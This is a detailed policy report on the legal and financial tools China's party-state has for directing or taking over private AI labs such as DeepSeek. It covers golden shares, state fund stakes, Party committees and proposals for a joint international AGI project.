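# China's legal instruments for directing and taking over private technology firms

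## The Chinese state, its AI labs and the idea of a joint project

Private companies train most of China's leading artificial intelligence (AI) models. The Chinese Communist Party and the government it leads (together, the party-state) can direct these companies in many ways, although they do not own most of them. State funds can hold small stakes that carry a veto, and Party members organise inside the firm. Security laws require companies to help the authorities, regulators can fine a company or take over its management, and officials decide which technology, deals and people may cross the border. Some of these powers rest on detailed statutes, while others rest on little more than informal instructions, such as a phone call from a regulator.

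These powers have become newly relevant because several researchers who fear an AI race between the United States and China propose that governments pool their most advanced AI development in one international body. Washington would then have to bring in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Beijing would have to bring in companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Whether Beijing could hand over labs it does not own by decree depends on what the body would need from a lab and on who in China can order whom to do what.

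### Plans for pooling AI development

Advocates of a joint project, in which several states would develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) together, usually compare it to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded in 1954. The comparison is mostly about money. Accelerators became too expensive for universities and then for small countries, so states shared the cost of one big machine. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sees the same pressure in AI and expects a single training run to cost 10 to 100 billion dollars within a decade if past trends hold. But Belfield also explains that the comparison fails on security, because rivals can share physics that has little military use, while frontier AI has many military uses and a spy who copies a model has the whole product. Belfield therefore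 prefers the example of the F-35 fighter, which the United States develops with allies whose access depends on what they pay.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an early and drastic version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. One heavily guarded facility would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and member states would ban training runs elsewhere that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. That limit is low, since GPT-4 took about twenty times as many by Belfield's figures. The proposal did not address whether any government would agree to it. A more recent design, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), borrows from Intelsat, the treaty organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites. Members would hire one or more existing companies to build artificial general intelligence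 (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI that does essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people do. They would pay for much larger training runs than the market would, and stop frontier training outside the project. Each founding state would hold an encrypted part of the model weights, the numbers a trained model consists of, and the United States would have 52% of the votes. Forethought presents all this as work in progress.

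China's role varies widely from plan to plan. Hausenloy and colleagues name the United States and China as possible champions of their consortium and suggest Singapore as a host, partly because it has good relations with both. Forethought leaves China off its list of founders because it presumes Washington would refuse, but encourages China to join later. It also leaves Taiwan off the list to make that easier. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, would also begin with the United States and its allies, but warns that the China question "can't be postponed for too long". Belfield considers a joint project between the two powers neither feasible nor desirable. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, leave out both countries and address mid-sized economies that do not want to depend on either.

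The boldest proposal on China's role appeared in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. It would merge a leading American lab with a leading Chinese one, combining their talent, knowledge and intellectual property. The merger is meant to overcome distrust between the two governments. If they only promised to share their best models, either could hide its best and share its second best. Both governments could be sure of having the best model if they shared a lab that stayed ahead of all others.

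Other plans need China's cooperation without pooling anything. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which the two powers would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* (July 2026) recommends a deal that Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes as arms control with joint regulation of frontier development. Either plan would require Beijing to restrain its labs, which is much less demanding than handing them over to a joint project.

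All of this is politically a long way off. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that an international monopoly on advanced AI research would face some of the same obstacles that have long frustrated plans for international control of atomic energy. They are more hopeful about joint safety research. Still, Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported a dialogue on AI between the two governments that September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails.

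### The labs Beijing would have to deliver

Seven names come up most often:

- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which in early 2025 was still its only source of money.
- Alibaba's Qwen team works inside the e-commerce and cloud computing group.
- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, makes the Doubao chatbot.
- Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, trains the Hunyuan models.
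- Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models and counts Alibaba among its investors.
- Zhipu, also in Beijing, has its roots in Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models.
- MiniMax, in Shanghai, builds models for text, speech and video.

Most of China's AI labs are private, meaning that the state does not control them through a majority of the shares. This definition includes publicly traded companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

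The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, judged that DeepSeek's R1 model put China at the global frontier in early 2025. Chinese labs got there with far less hardware. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the US had about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 and China had 15%. China's chips were also scattered across many small clusters, a good number of them underused, according to a staged debate in the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025 on whether China was racing towards AGI.

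The founders were far more ambitious about AGI than the government. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, called AGI the company's destination, and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. ChinaTalk nevertheless judged that the sceptic had won the debate, having found no central AGI programme and no national effort to concentrate resources. That assessment is dated, and ChinaTalk warned that things could change, but Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still did not see China as bent on a race to superintelligence. China has state-backed institutes, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Pengcheng Laboratory, but no national AGI champion that the government could sign over to a joint project, so a serious Chinese contribution would have to come from the companies.

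### Who can give a binding order

Decisions of this size start in the Party. Its Politburo, which has about two dozen officials, and the smaller Standing Committee at its head set the direction for the whole state. Officials treat a Politburo statement as an instruction, even though it is not a law that companies can break. They can carry it out in surprising ways.

In spring 2023 the Politburo called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or just general-purpose AI. A couple of months later, as ChinaTalk recounts, an article in the *People's Daily* defined it modestly as AI that can do more than one task. The industry ministry added the topic to a funding round and asked for data centres with 1,024 graphics chips, a tiny number by American standards. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong announced programmes whose details focused on healthcare, city management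 and self-driving cars. The Politburo's call reached every level of government, and each level turned it into something more ordinary. An order to hand over a named company would leave much less room for interpretation, but the same ministries and cities would have to carry it out.

To bind a company in law, a state body has to put the Party's wishes into one of several legal forms.

| Form | Who issues it | What it can do | Example |
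|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The National People's Congress (the legislature) or its Standing Committee | Can authorise the taking of private property and limits on personal freedom | Data Security Law (2021) |
| Administrative regulation | The State Council, China's cabinet | Fills in the statutes and binds companies nationwide | Regulations on network data security (in force since 2025) |
| Ministry rule | Ministries and other central agencies, often jointly | Applies higher law to one field | Interim measures on generative AI (2023) |
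| Local regulation | Provincial and city people's congresses | Binds within the locality and must not contradict national law | Shanghai's regulation on promoting the AI industry (2022) |
| Informal guidance | Any office | Has no legal force of its own | A notice, or a summons to a meeting |

Under China's Legislation Law, only a statute can authorize the taking of private property, and ministries cannot cut companies' rights or add to their duties without a basis in higher law. On paper, no ministry can seize a lab on its own authority. However, the Party also leads the legislature, which weakens this protection. On 28 May 2020, the National People's Congress called for a national security law for Hong Kong, and its Standing Committee passed one on 30 June. If the top leadership wanted a statute for taking over AI labs, it could probably get one within weeks.

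Below that level, things are much less orderly. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and data, is both a state agency and the office of a Party commission. In April 2023 it published a draft rule on generative AI that required all training data and output to be true and accurate, a standard the Carnegie Endowment calls effectively impossible. Scholars published proposed changes, and the search company Baidu lobbied quietly. The final version, issued in July, was much less strict. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning body, signed it second, after the CAC and ahead of five other agencies, and the order of signatures is a fair guide to influence in Chinese government. So companies can get an agency to change its rules, at least when the leadership is worried about growth, as it was that year.

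The same episode shows how the state uses guidance. After the rule came out, a standards committee with ties to the CAC wrote detailed technical documents on how developers should comply. These were not law, but companies that needed the CAC's approval had a strong reason to follow them. Because the CAC can withhold that approval, it seldom needs to issue a formal order. Baidu showed its Ernie chatbot in March 2023, then waited months for permission to open it to the public.

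Local governments have interests of their own. They compete to turn their cities into AI hubs, using subsidies, research parks and public investment funds, and a local government that has spent years supporting a successful lab would not want it to move abroad.

A lab's last resort would be the courts, which the Party leads through its political-legal committees. China's constitution protects the courts from interference by administrative bodies, social organisations and individuals, but does not list the Party. A company can sue over a particular official act and ask the judges to examine the guidance behind it, but they cannot strike down a statute or a State Council regulation. A lab might win against a local office that overstepped its powers, but it would have very little hope of overturning a decision by the top leadership.

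### What there is to hand over

A lab consists of at least five things, and an order that transfers one of them does not necessarily transfer the others.

1. Ownership: the shares, and with them the right to appoint managers, sell the business or close it.
2. Staff: the researchers and engineers, in the place where the project wants them.
3. Model weights and code: the trained models, the software and data that produced them, and the records of what the lab tried.
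4. Computers: the chips and data centres, which a lab may own or may rent from a cloud company.
5. Continued willing work: the effort and judgement that go into the next model.

Weights and code are the easiest to move because they are files. DeepSeek has published the weights of R1 for anyone to download, so only unreleased models and the methods behind them would be worth negotiating over. But copying files leaves the originals in place, so a project that wants a monopoly would also need assurance that the lab has deleted its own copy or stopped building on it. Computers are harder to move because they are heavy and need a power supply, but a lab that hands over its chips no longer has them.

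The fifth item is the hardest to compel and may be the most valuable. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that Meta struggled to reach the frontier, despite having plenty of chips and data, partly because it lacked enough leading researchers, while DeepSeek came close with far fewer resources. These are outsiders' interpretations of two companies and prove little on their own, but they are consistent with how the labs compete for researchers. Forethought raises the concern that even in the United States the best researchers might be reluctant to join a government project. An engineer whom the state has assigned to a foreign consortium can come to work every day and contribute nothing of value, and a supervisor would have trouble proving it.

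The plans also differ in which of the five they call for. The merger proposed in Lawfare needs staff, code and willing work, but perhaps not a change of ownership. Brundage would let companies commit computing power in small steps, 1% and then 3%, and add their secret methods once security is good enough. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* asks for the least. Under its draft treaty, China would contribute money or services, seek permission for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, and accept checks that its models were not learning to automate AI research. No Chinese lab would have to change hands. Beijing would only have to make its labs obey the treaty's limits, and its regulators already license and inspect companies every day.

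## Special management shares and other state stakes

Besides regulating private technology companies, the Chinese state buys shares in them. Some are special management shares, which most people outside China call golden shares. These are small stakes, usually about 1%, with rights such as a board seat or a veto. State funds also buy ordinary shares, which can add up to a much larger part of a company and still give the state less say in it. Nearly all the known golden shares are in companies that publish news and video. The state's stakes in AI labs, including DeepSeek, appear to be ordinary shares.

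### From state media to private platforms

European governments used golden shares in the 1980s to keep a veto over companies they were privatising, and the Party later took up the idea. Its reform agenda of November 2013 called for trials of such shares in important state media companies that were becoming commercial businesses. According to Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024), a study of Chinese corporate records, the plan was to let media companies raise private and even foreign money and compete abroad, while a small state stake preserved the government's influence.

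The state first planned to use special management shares to keep some control of companies it was selling, but officials soon used them to buy influence over companies it had never owned. In 2016, China's media regulator advised state groups taking such shares to demand at least 1% of the company, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times.

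The CAC wrote special management shares into its rules on online news in May 2017. DigiChina's *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017), an English translation, lists the higher laws and orders behind the rules as the Cybersecurity Law, the State Council's regulation on internet information services and a State Council notice on the CAC's authority. None of the three is about share ownership. The Chinese text applies the share provision only to providers that meet certain conditions and leaves the details to further CAC measures, though Sayari reads it as an order to all online news providers.

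These rules are a weak legal basis for making a private company sell part of itself. But a company needs a CAC licence to offer news online, so one that wants to keep its licence has an obvious reason to agree to a sale. The rules don't apply to an AI lab that publishes no news, though its chatbot may still need the CAC's approval.

### How 1% can come with a veto

Most Chinese subsidiaries, and DeepSeek's main company, are limited liability companies. Under the Company Law, their shareholders vote in proportion to their subscribed capital unless the charter provides otherwise. The founders and a new investor can write almost any division of power into the charter. For example, they can let a 1% holder nominate a director and require that director's approval for certain decisions. Such terms need no special type of share, and companies used them long before the latest revision of the law.

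That revision, which the legislature passed in December 2023 and which took effect in July 2024, added a second route for joint-stock companies, the form a company takes before it lists on a Chinese stock exchange. They may now issue:

- shares that come first or last when the company distributes profits or remaining assets
- shares with more or fewer votes than ordinary ones
- shares whose owner needs the company's consent to sell them
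- other classes that the State Council permits.

The last item matters most here because it would let China's cabinet create a formal golden share for joint-stock companies by regulation, without new legislation. Once a company has sold shares to the public, it cannot issue new shares with extra votes, though it can keep those it issued earlier. A state investor that wanted extra votes in a lab would therefore have to get them before the lab went public.

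Without a special clause, a 1% stake carries very little power. Changing the charter, raising or cutting capital, merging and dissolving the company all require two-thirds of the votes, so a shareholder needs more than a third to block them. A golden share's power therefore depends on its clauses, which companies seldom publish.

### The known cases

The main reported purchases are these.

| Company and date | Subsidiary | State buyer | State-linked director | Reported rights |
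|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo, a social network (2020) | Beijing Weimeng Chuangke | Wangtou Tongda, owned by the CAC's investment fund | One seat | Veto over some content and financing decisions |
| ByteDance (April 2021) | Beijing ByteDance Technology, now Beijing Douyin Information Service | Wangtou Zhongwen, owned by a CAC-linked fund and two other state groups | Wu Shugang | Vote on strategy, deals and top pay; veto over the chief editor |
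| Kuaishou, a video app (2022) | Beijing Kuaishou Technology | Beijing Radio and Television Station | Shi Yesen | Unknown; Kuaishou denied that the buyer had a veto |
| Alibaba (January 2023) | Guangzhou Lujiao | Wangtou Suicheng, owned by the CAC's investment fund | Zhou Mo | Unknown |
| Tencent (October 2023) | Shenzhen Yayue Technology | Wangtou Zhicheng, a CAC-linked company | Unknown | Unknown |

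The ByteDance case is the best documented, because the Financial Times saw the subsidiary's charter. The state groups paid CNY 2 million for their 1%, which valued ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary at CNY 200 million when the whole group was worth well over $100 billion. ByteDance would not have sold shares at that price to raise money, so the purchase was about the rights attached to them.

Wu Shugang, whom the state groups nominated, holds one of the three seats on the board. He previously ran the CAC division that supervises online commentary. He votes on business strategy, investment plans, mergers, the distribution of profits, and the choice and pay of the top three executives. The other two directors can outvote him on some of these matters, but they cannot outvote him on content. The subsidiary needs his approval to appoint or dismiss its editor-in-chief, who acts as chief censor,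 and he can chair the content safety committee or name its chair. He can also call a board meeting at any time.

Sayari, citing the Wall Street Journal, offers another explanation for the state's purchase, linking it to the Trump administration's attempt in 2020 to force a sale of TikTok's American business and presenting it as a way for Beijing to secure control of TikTok's algorithm. The dates fit this explanation, but the powers in the charter fit it less well because they mostly concern Douyin and the news app Toutiao, for which the subsidiary holds the licences. ByteDance said that the subsidiary had no say in its global operations. Beijing also had a more direct way to keep the algorithm in China, since it could refuse permission to export it.

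Weibo, which is listed in New York, disclosed more about its state stake than most companies. Its filings list a price of about CNY 10.7 million and a veto over certain content decisions and future financing. In Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*, Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor who studies Chinese regulation, said the stakes in Weibo and ByteDance gave the state a director, a veto over important corporate decisions and a more direct say over content.

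The evidence on Alibaba is weaker. State money had already gone into a company belonging to Youku, Alibaba's video service, in 2022. Two people involved in the January 2023 purchase told the Financial Times that the CAC wanted tighter control over content at Youku and the web browser UCWeb. The new director, Zhou Mo, has the same name as a mid-level CAC official, but this does not prove they are the same person. Chinese company records do not label golden shares, so Sayari also had to rely on indirect clues. It looked for a stake of about 1%, a state owner somewhere up the ownership chain, and a new director with no history in the business.

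Companies have some room to bargain, at least over who the buyer is. In early 2023 Tencent was pushing for a state entity from Shenzhen, its home city, and the video site Bilibili wanted one from Shanghai. A Beijing broadcaster bought into Kuaishou. Tencent apparently did not get a Shenzhen buyer, since its eventual shareholder has the same officers as the entities that bought into Weibo, ByteDance and Alibaba.

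All these stakes are in Chinese operating subsidiaries, not in the offshore parent companies that foreign investors own. Their known purpose is to control what the Chinese public reads and watches. Neither Sayari nor the Financial Times connects any of them to the teams that train Doubao, Qwen or Hunyuan. Wu can pick a censor for Douyin, but nothing in the reported charter lets him order ByteDance to hand over a model. Sayari warns that the state could extend the system to other industries. A national fund's purchase of a small stake in DeepSeek in 2026 at first looked like such an extension.

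### DeepSeek takes outside money

In June 2026 DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round, at about CNY 50 billion. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about CNY 20 billion of his own money. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that earlier speculation had the state's giant semiconductor fund leading the round instead.

The state's small investment in DeepSeek's first funding round came from the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which paid a little under CNY 1 billion. The government launched the AI fund in early 2025 with CNY 60 billion from the third phase of that same semiconductor fund. A filing of 14 July, which 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) reported, lists the AI fund as a direct shareholder with 0.28% and a partnership called Hangzhou Chengli with 8.52%. Tencent, the battery maker CATL and other companies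 and investment firms backed the partnership.

In a limited partnership, the limited partners supply money and share in the profits, while a managing partner makes the decisions. The managing partner here is a company 99% owned by Liang. So Tencent has an economic interest in DeepSeek, but Liang's company decides how the partnership votes.

Several reports also say that the AI fund was the only outside investor to get voting rights. The most detailed is 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. It says all the other investors had to put their money into an entity that Liang controls, give up their votes and keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of who owns China's leading AI labs, describes the same terms but also takes them from press reports, so it doesn't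 independently confirm them.

The filings partly support the reports. They show the fund as a direct shareholder in DeepSeek, so it very likely can vote, although the company's charter, which is not public, could remove that right. No report mentions a board seat, a veto or any other special right, and without one a 0.28% stake is not a golden share in any useful sense.

The second round, which DeepSeek registered in November 2026, was twice as big. Press reports put the round at CNY 105.5 billion and the company's value at CNY 615.5 billion, or about 92 billion dollars. DeepSeek has not published the terms. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), the investors used a new partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, which holds 17.3%. Tencent and CATL are its largest contributors, followed by the state-owned phone company China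 Mobile and an arm of the brokerage Citic Securities. China Telecom also invested.

State investors supplied about 27% of the money in this round, up from 2% in the first. However, 郑 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* that investors in the second partnership have no votes either, and Liang's company runs this one too.

DeepSeek could dictate these terms because far more people wanted to invest than it had room for. 杨 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* that the company vetted investors and turned at least one away. Some asked for better terms, but DeepSeek would not negotiate, and it gave investors few documents about the company. At least one state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from investing through such a structure. These details come from unnamed people close to the deal, but they are consistent with the filings.

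### Working out the state's share

A company's registered capital is the total that its shareholders have formally subscribed. Each shareholder's stake is its subscription divided by that total. Investors in a successful start-up pay far more than the amount they subscribe, and the extra goes into the company's reserves, so DeepSeek can raise CNY 105.5 billion while its registered capital grows by only a few million.

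In the second round the registered capital rose from CNY 16.447 million to CNY 19.919 million, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). The AI fund's 0.28% of the old total comes to a nominal CNY 46,000. If the fund had bought nothing more, its stake would have shrunk to:

0.28% × 16.447 / 19.919 ≈ 0.23%

But the fund probably did buy more. The Information reported that it put in another CNY 1 billion, which would buy about 0.16% of the company at a valuation of CNY 615.5 billion. According to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026), the partnership subscribed CNY 3.439 million of the CNY 3.471 million in new registered capital. The remaining CNY 32,000 or so, which went to someone else, closely matches the reported investment because it is also about 0.16% of the company. The fund is not among the partnership's 31 outside investors, so it must have bought directly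 if it bought at all. Its total stake is therefore most likely around 0.39%.

China Mobile supplied 7.65% of the capital in the second partnership, which holds 17.265% of DeepSeek. This gives it an indirect interest of about 1.3%, over three times the AI fund's stake, but no vote.

WireScreen put Liang's holding at 81.6% before the second round. The new shares dilute it to 67.4%, which matches the 67.42% that IT之家 reported afterwards. If votes follow capital and Liang's company casts those of both partnerships, he controls more than 90% of the votes. Even without the partnerships, he would have just over the two-thirds that the law requires for the biggest decisions. Another large round would take his own holding below two-thirds, but he would still control almost the same share of the votes as long as new investors come in on the same terms.

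### What the AI fund can block and what it cannot force

Under the ordinary rules, the AI fund cannot block any decision at DeepSeek. It would need more than a third of the votes to stop a merger or a change to the charter, and it has well under 1%.

A shareholder in a limited liability company can read the charter, the minutes of shareholder and board meetings and the financial reports, and can ask to inspect the account books. The company may refuse to open the books if it has good reason to think the shareholder has an improper purpose. Those who invest through the partnerships do not automatically have these rights against DeepSeek itself. The right to information may be more useful than the vote to a state fund that wants to know how a secretive lab spends its money, but it does not cover the model weights or the lab's research.

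The fund may also have undisclosed rights, in the charter or in a private agreement with Liang. This could become clearer fairly soon, because DeepSeek has reportedly hired Citic Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's technology exchange, and a prospectus would have to disclose any unusual voting arrangements.

If the fund had a veto like Wu's, it could block some of DeepSeek's decisions, such as merging with a foreign company or replacing a key manager, but it could not make DeepSeek do anything. A shareholder owns shares, not the company's property, so the fund could not take the model weights or reassign the engineers. It also could not force another shareholder to sell. A veto is therefore nearly useless for handing a lab to a joint project and is better suited to blocking a handover that the state does not want.

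An official who wanted to direct DeepSeek through company law would do better to put pressure on Liang than to buy shares. Liang can outvote everyone else, so his agreement, willing or not, would give the official the legal owner's consent to almost anything. Buying enough shares to outvote him would cost hundreds of billions of yuan at the current valuation, and he would have to agree to sell them.

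### Coordination or control

Small stakes give the state little control, so it must have other reasons for buying them. Zhang argued in an essay in The Wire China, published while the AI fund was still negotiating with DeepSeek, that the purpose is coordination. She compared the Chinese state to a company that runs a large digital platform, because the state attracts firms with subsidies, regulates how they deal with one another and makes it hard for them to leave. The AI fund invests along the supply chain, from chip design to applications. If DeepSeek builds its models to run well on Chinese chips, demand for those chips rises, and developers who use the models come to rely on Chinese hardware. A stake in DeepSeek helps keep its product plans in line with this strategy.

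This explains the fund's other investments well, but it is less clear that the stake in DeepSeek changed anything. Zhang herself notes that DeepSeek was already working closely with Huawei to adapt its V4 models to Huawei's chips before the fund invested. American export controls had given it a strong reason to do so. The investment may still strengthen the arrangement.

The evidence that the state uses these stakes for control comes mainly from golden shares in media companies, where it is convincing. The CAC was usually the buyer, the director at ByteDance was a career censor, and the shares' strongest known powers concern content. For DeepSeek, the best evidence is that the AI fund kept its vote when the other investors had to give theirs up, which suggests that either the fund insisted or Liang thought it unwise to ask it to do the same. But China Mobile, China Telecom and the other state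 investors put in far more money and accepted no votes, which a state seeking control would be unlikely to allow.

Another explanation for state stakes is that most investment money in China now comes from the state. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) cites data from the research firm Zerone showing that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed to China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. A start-up that raises several rounds will almost certainly end up with state money, whether or not officials want influence over it.

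Moonshot's Beijing company, for example, has thirteen direct shareholders, none of them a government body. WireScreen traced the funds and partnerships among them back to their investors and found eighteen government bodies with a combined 18.1%. The national pension fund has the most, at 7.4%, followed by Shenzhen's finance bureau with 2.7%, and the smallest stake, 0.1%, belongs to a district office. These figures come from multiplying the stakes at each layer of ownership, and WireScreen counts state-owned enterprises and government guidance funds separately.

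On paper, the state owns far more of Moonshot than of DeepSeek, and eighteen times the usual golden share. But the state bodies hold their stakes through funds that other people manage. To use those stakes, a finance bureau in Shenzhen, a city government in Yangzhou and a pension fund in Beijing would have to coordinate, then persuade the fund managers to act together. Yang Zhilin, the founder, would still have 51.8%. The stakes therefore give the state less power than Wu Shugang's 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary.

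Other AI labs also have state investors. At Zhipu, government bodies hold 4.9% and Tsinghua University another 3.5%, while eight shareholders who act together hold 30.2%. StepFun, a smaller lab in Shanghai, took money from the city's state investors in January 2026.

Coordination and the search for financial returns explain the state's holdings in the labs better than control does, because the party-state can control a lab without buying shares in it.

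The investments may even make a handover harder. Zhang warns that if the American government took stakes in AI companies, it might hesitate to act against them because doing so would hurt its own investment. Beijing could hesitate for the same reason. China Mobile has put roughly CNY 8 billion into DeepSeek, and a national pension fund has money in Moonshot. If Beijing transferred either lab to a joint project for less than it was worth, state bodies would be among the investors who lost money.

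## Party committees inside private companies

The Communist Party can have an organisation inside a private company without owning shares in it. Party members at the company can form a branch, a general branch or a committee, depending on how many of them there are. These organisations help run state-owned companies but have far less formal power in private ones, where outsiders disagree about their purpose.

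### How a company gets one

The constitution of the Communist Party of China (2017) calls for a primary organisation, the lowest unit of the Party's hierarchy, in every workplace with three or more full members, meaning members who have completed a probationary year. A higher Party body has to approve the unit. For a private company, that body is usually the Party committee of a city district or an industrial park. The approval rule already appears in China Daily's *Party Constitution* (2007), a translation of an earlier version.

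Party rules for state firms, translated by the American think tank CSIS, require a full committee where there are more than 100 party members. Smaller groups form a general branch or a branch. Several companies can also share a branch. Xinhua's *The Party in action* (2026) quotes the head of a joint branch for foreign-funded banks in Shanghai's financial district.

The Party constitution binds Party members but not companies. Article 18 of the *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) does bind companies. It provides for party organisations in companies, in line with the Party constitution, and requires each company to give them the "necessary conditions" for their activities, which in practice means a room, some time and perhaps some money. The duty covers private and foreign-owned companies and was already in the previous version of the law. An owner may not keep the Party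 out, but Article 18 does not require the owner to consult the party organisation or give it a vote, a board seat or access to the company's documents.

### Leading a state firm, guiding a private one

The Party's role in state firms has grown. The Party constitution once described the party organisation there as the "political nucleus", in Beijing Review's (2007) translation. Since 2017 it has given the Party committee of a state firm a leading role, which includes discussing and deciding major matters. The revised Company Law has a matching clause for state-funded companies, and the lawyers Lewis and Wang note that it also covers foreign-invested companies in which the state has a controlling share. If such a company plans a merger, the committee discusses it before the board does. The committee's opinion is influential because the Party also chooses the company's top managers.

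The Party constitution gives party organisations in private firms softer tasks. They carry out Party policy, guide the company and supervise its compliance with the law, lead the trade union and the Communist Youth League, bring the staff together and promote the company's healthy development. "Supervise" can be interpreted most broadly, but none of these tasks includes deciding what the company makes or who owns it.

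DeepSeek counts as a private company under this distinction. Party committees have the leading role only in companies that the state wholly owns or controls, so the national AI fund's stake in DeepSeek, which is well under 1%, does not give a committee that role there.

### Counting them

There is no recent official count of private companies with a party organisation. Newsgd's *CPC membership tops 101 mln as Party marks 105th anniversary* (2026) gives the newest general figure of 5.43 million primary party organisations at the end of 2025, up 181,000 in a year. These include units in villages, schools and government offices. China had more than 58 million private enterprises in 2025, according to CGTN's *What's been fueling China's private sector since 2025?* (2026). Even if every primary organisation were in a different private company, fewer than one company in ten would have its own.

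Older official figures are very different, but they evidently leave out most small firms. The Party's Organisation Department reported that 1.88 million non-public firms, or 73.1% of the total, had party organisations at the end of 2017. That percentage implies a total of only 2.6 million firms, when China had about 27 million registered private companies. The percentage is probably more accurate for large companies, since a firm with thousands of employees will almost always have at least three Party members.

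These counts don't show how often an organisation meets, who runs it or whether managers listen to it. A committee with hundreds of members and a largely inactive branch each count as one organisation.

### What is known about technology companies

The clearest evidence of a Party presence in an AI lab comes from StepFun, in Shanghai. Xinhua, a state news agency, interviewed a Ms. Cui, who oversees Party affairs there. StepFun's office is in a tower with nearly 3,000 researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs. The Party runs a service centre in the tower, with yoga classes and resident cats. When StepFun's employees complained about the cost of parking and meals, the centre negotiated discounts for them. Xinhua chose a flattering example, so the story does not rule out other activities. It does show that a frontier AI lab has someone responsible for Party affairs who is in regular contact with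 the local Party apparatus.

In 2018, ByteDance's Party secretary was one of its vice-presidents. That April, after regulators closed ByteDance's joke app, the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised and promised to strengthen Party building, the official term for setting up Party organisations and making them more active. He made the promise under pressure from a regulator that could close his products, a power the company's own Party committee did not have.

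American politicians have compiled lists of such ties. In a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Senator Rick Scott's office and other lawmakers flagged party branches at Tencent Music and at Hesai, which makes sensors for self-driving cars, and wrote of "hidden Party control mechanisms". But the three-member rule makes a branch likely at any large Chinese company, so a branch alone is weak evidence of control.

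There is only indirect evidence that DeepSeek has a party branch. Exovera, a research firm, counted 139 research and development staff at the company in January 2025, most of them recent graduates of leading Chinese universities. Party members make up about 7% of China's population, and at that rate there would have been about ten among them, enough for a branch. DeepSeek's other ties to the party-state are better documented. Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next ‘DeepSeek Event’* notes that DeepSeek's Beijing company helped draft a national plan for data security standards in 2023 and that Liang Wenfeng advised the State Council at a forum in January 2025.

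The following month, the Party secretary of Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, held a meeting with local technology companies. Alibaba Cloud and the robot maker Unitree attended, but DeepSeek did not. Trivium China's *Did DeepSeek turn down a government invite?* (2025) suggests that DeepSeek more likely declined an invitation than was forgotten. That is a guess, and Liang did attend a meeting with Xi Jinping a few days later. Liang deals with Chinese leaders directly, so they would have little need for a Party branch secretary to reach him.

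### What companies wrote into their charters

The best data on the Party's formal role come from *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (Lin and Milhaupt 2021), which examines how listed companies responded to a campaign that began in 2015. In that campaign, the leadership told state firms to write the Party into their articles of association, and officials later circulated a model text. Lin and Milhaupt searched the disclosures of all 3,446 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2015 to 2018, checked the results by hand and recorded which of ten model clauses each company had adopted.

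The campaign required state firms to amend their charters, but about 10% had not done so by the end of 2018. Although it did not apply to private firms, 143 of 2,438 (5.9%) also amended theirs. The two groups adopted quite different clauses.

| Clause | State firms that amended | Private firms that amended |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the Party constitution | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Set up a Party committee | 99.7% | 98.6% |
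| Pay for Party activities | 90.3% | 80.0% |
| Board consults the committee before major decisions | 74.4% | 36.6% |
| Managers consult the committee before major decisions | 41.4% | 13.8% |
| Party can nominate directors and managers | 65.9% | 22.8% |
| Set up a Party discipline committee | 75.8% | 22.1% |
| Top executives also sit on the Party committee | 58.3% | 25.5% |
| Chairman is also Party secretary | 34.3% | 4.8% |
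| Full-time deputy Party secretary | 27.4% | 3.5% |

The first three clauses are largely symbolic, and most private firms went little further. Consultation by the board is a real concession because it gives the committee a formal chance to influence decisions, but only about 2% of all private companies in the sample made it.

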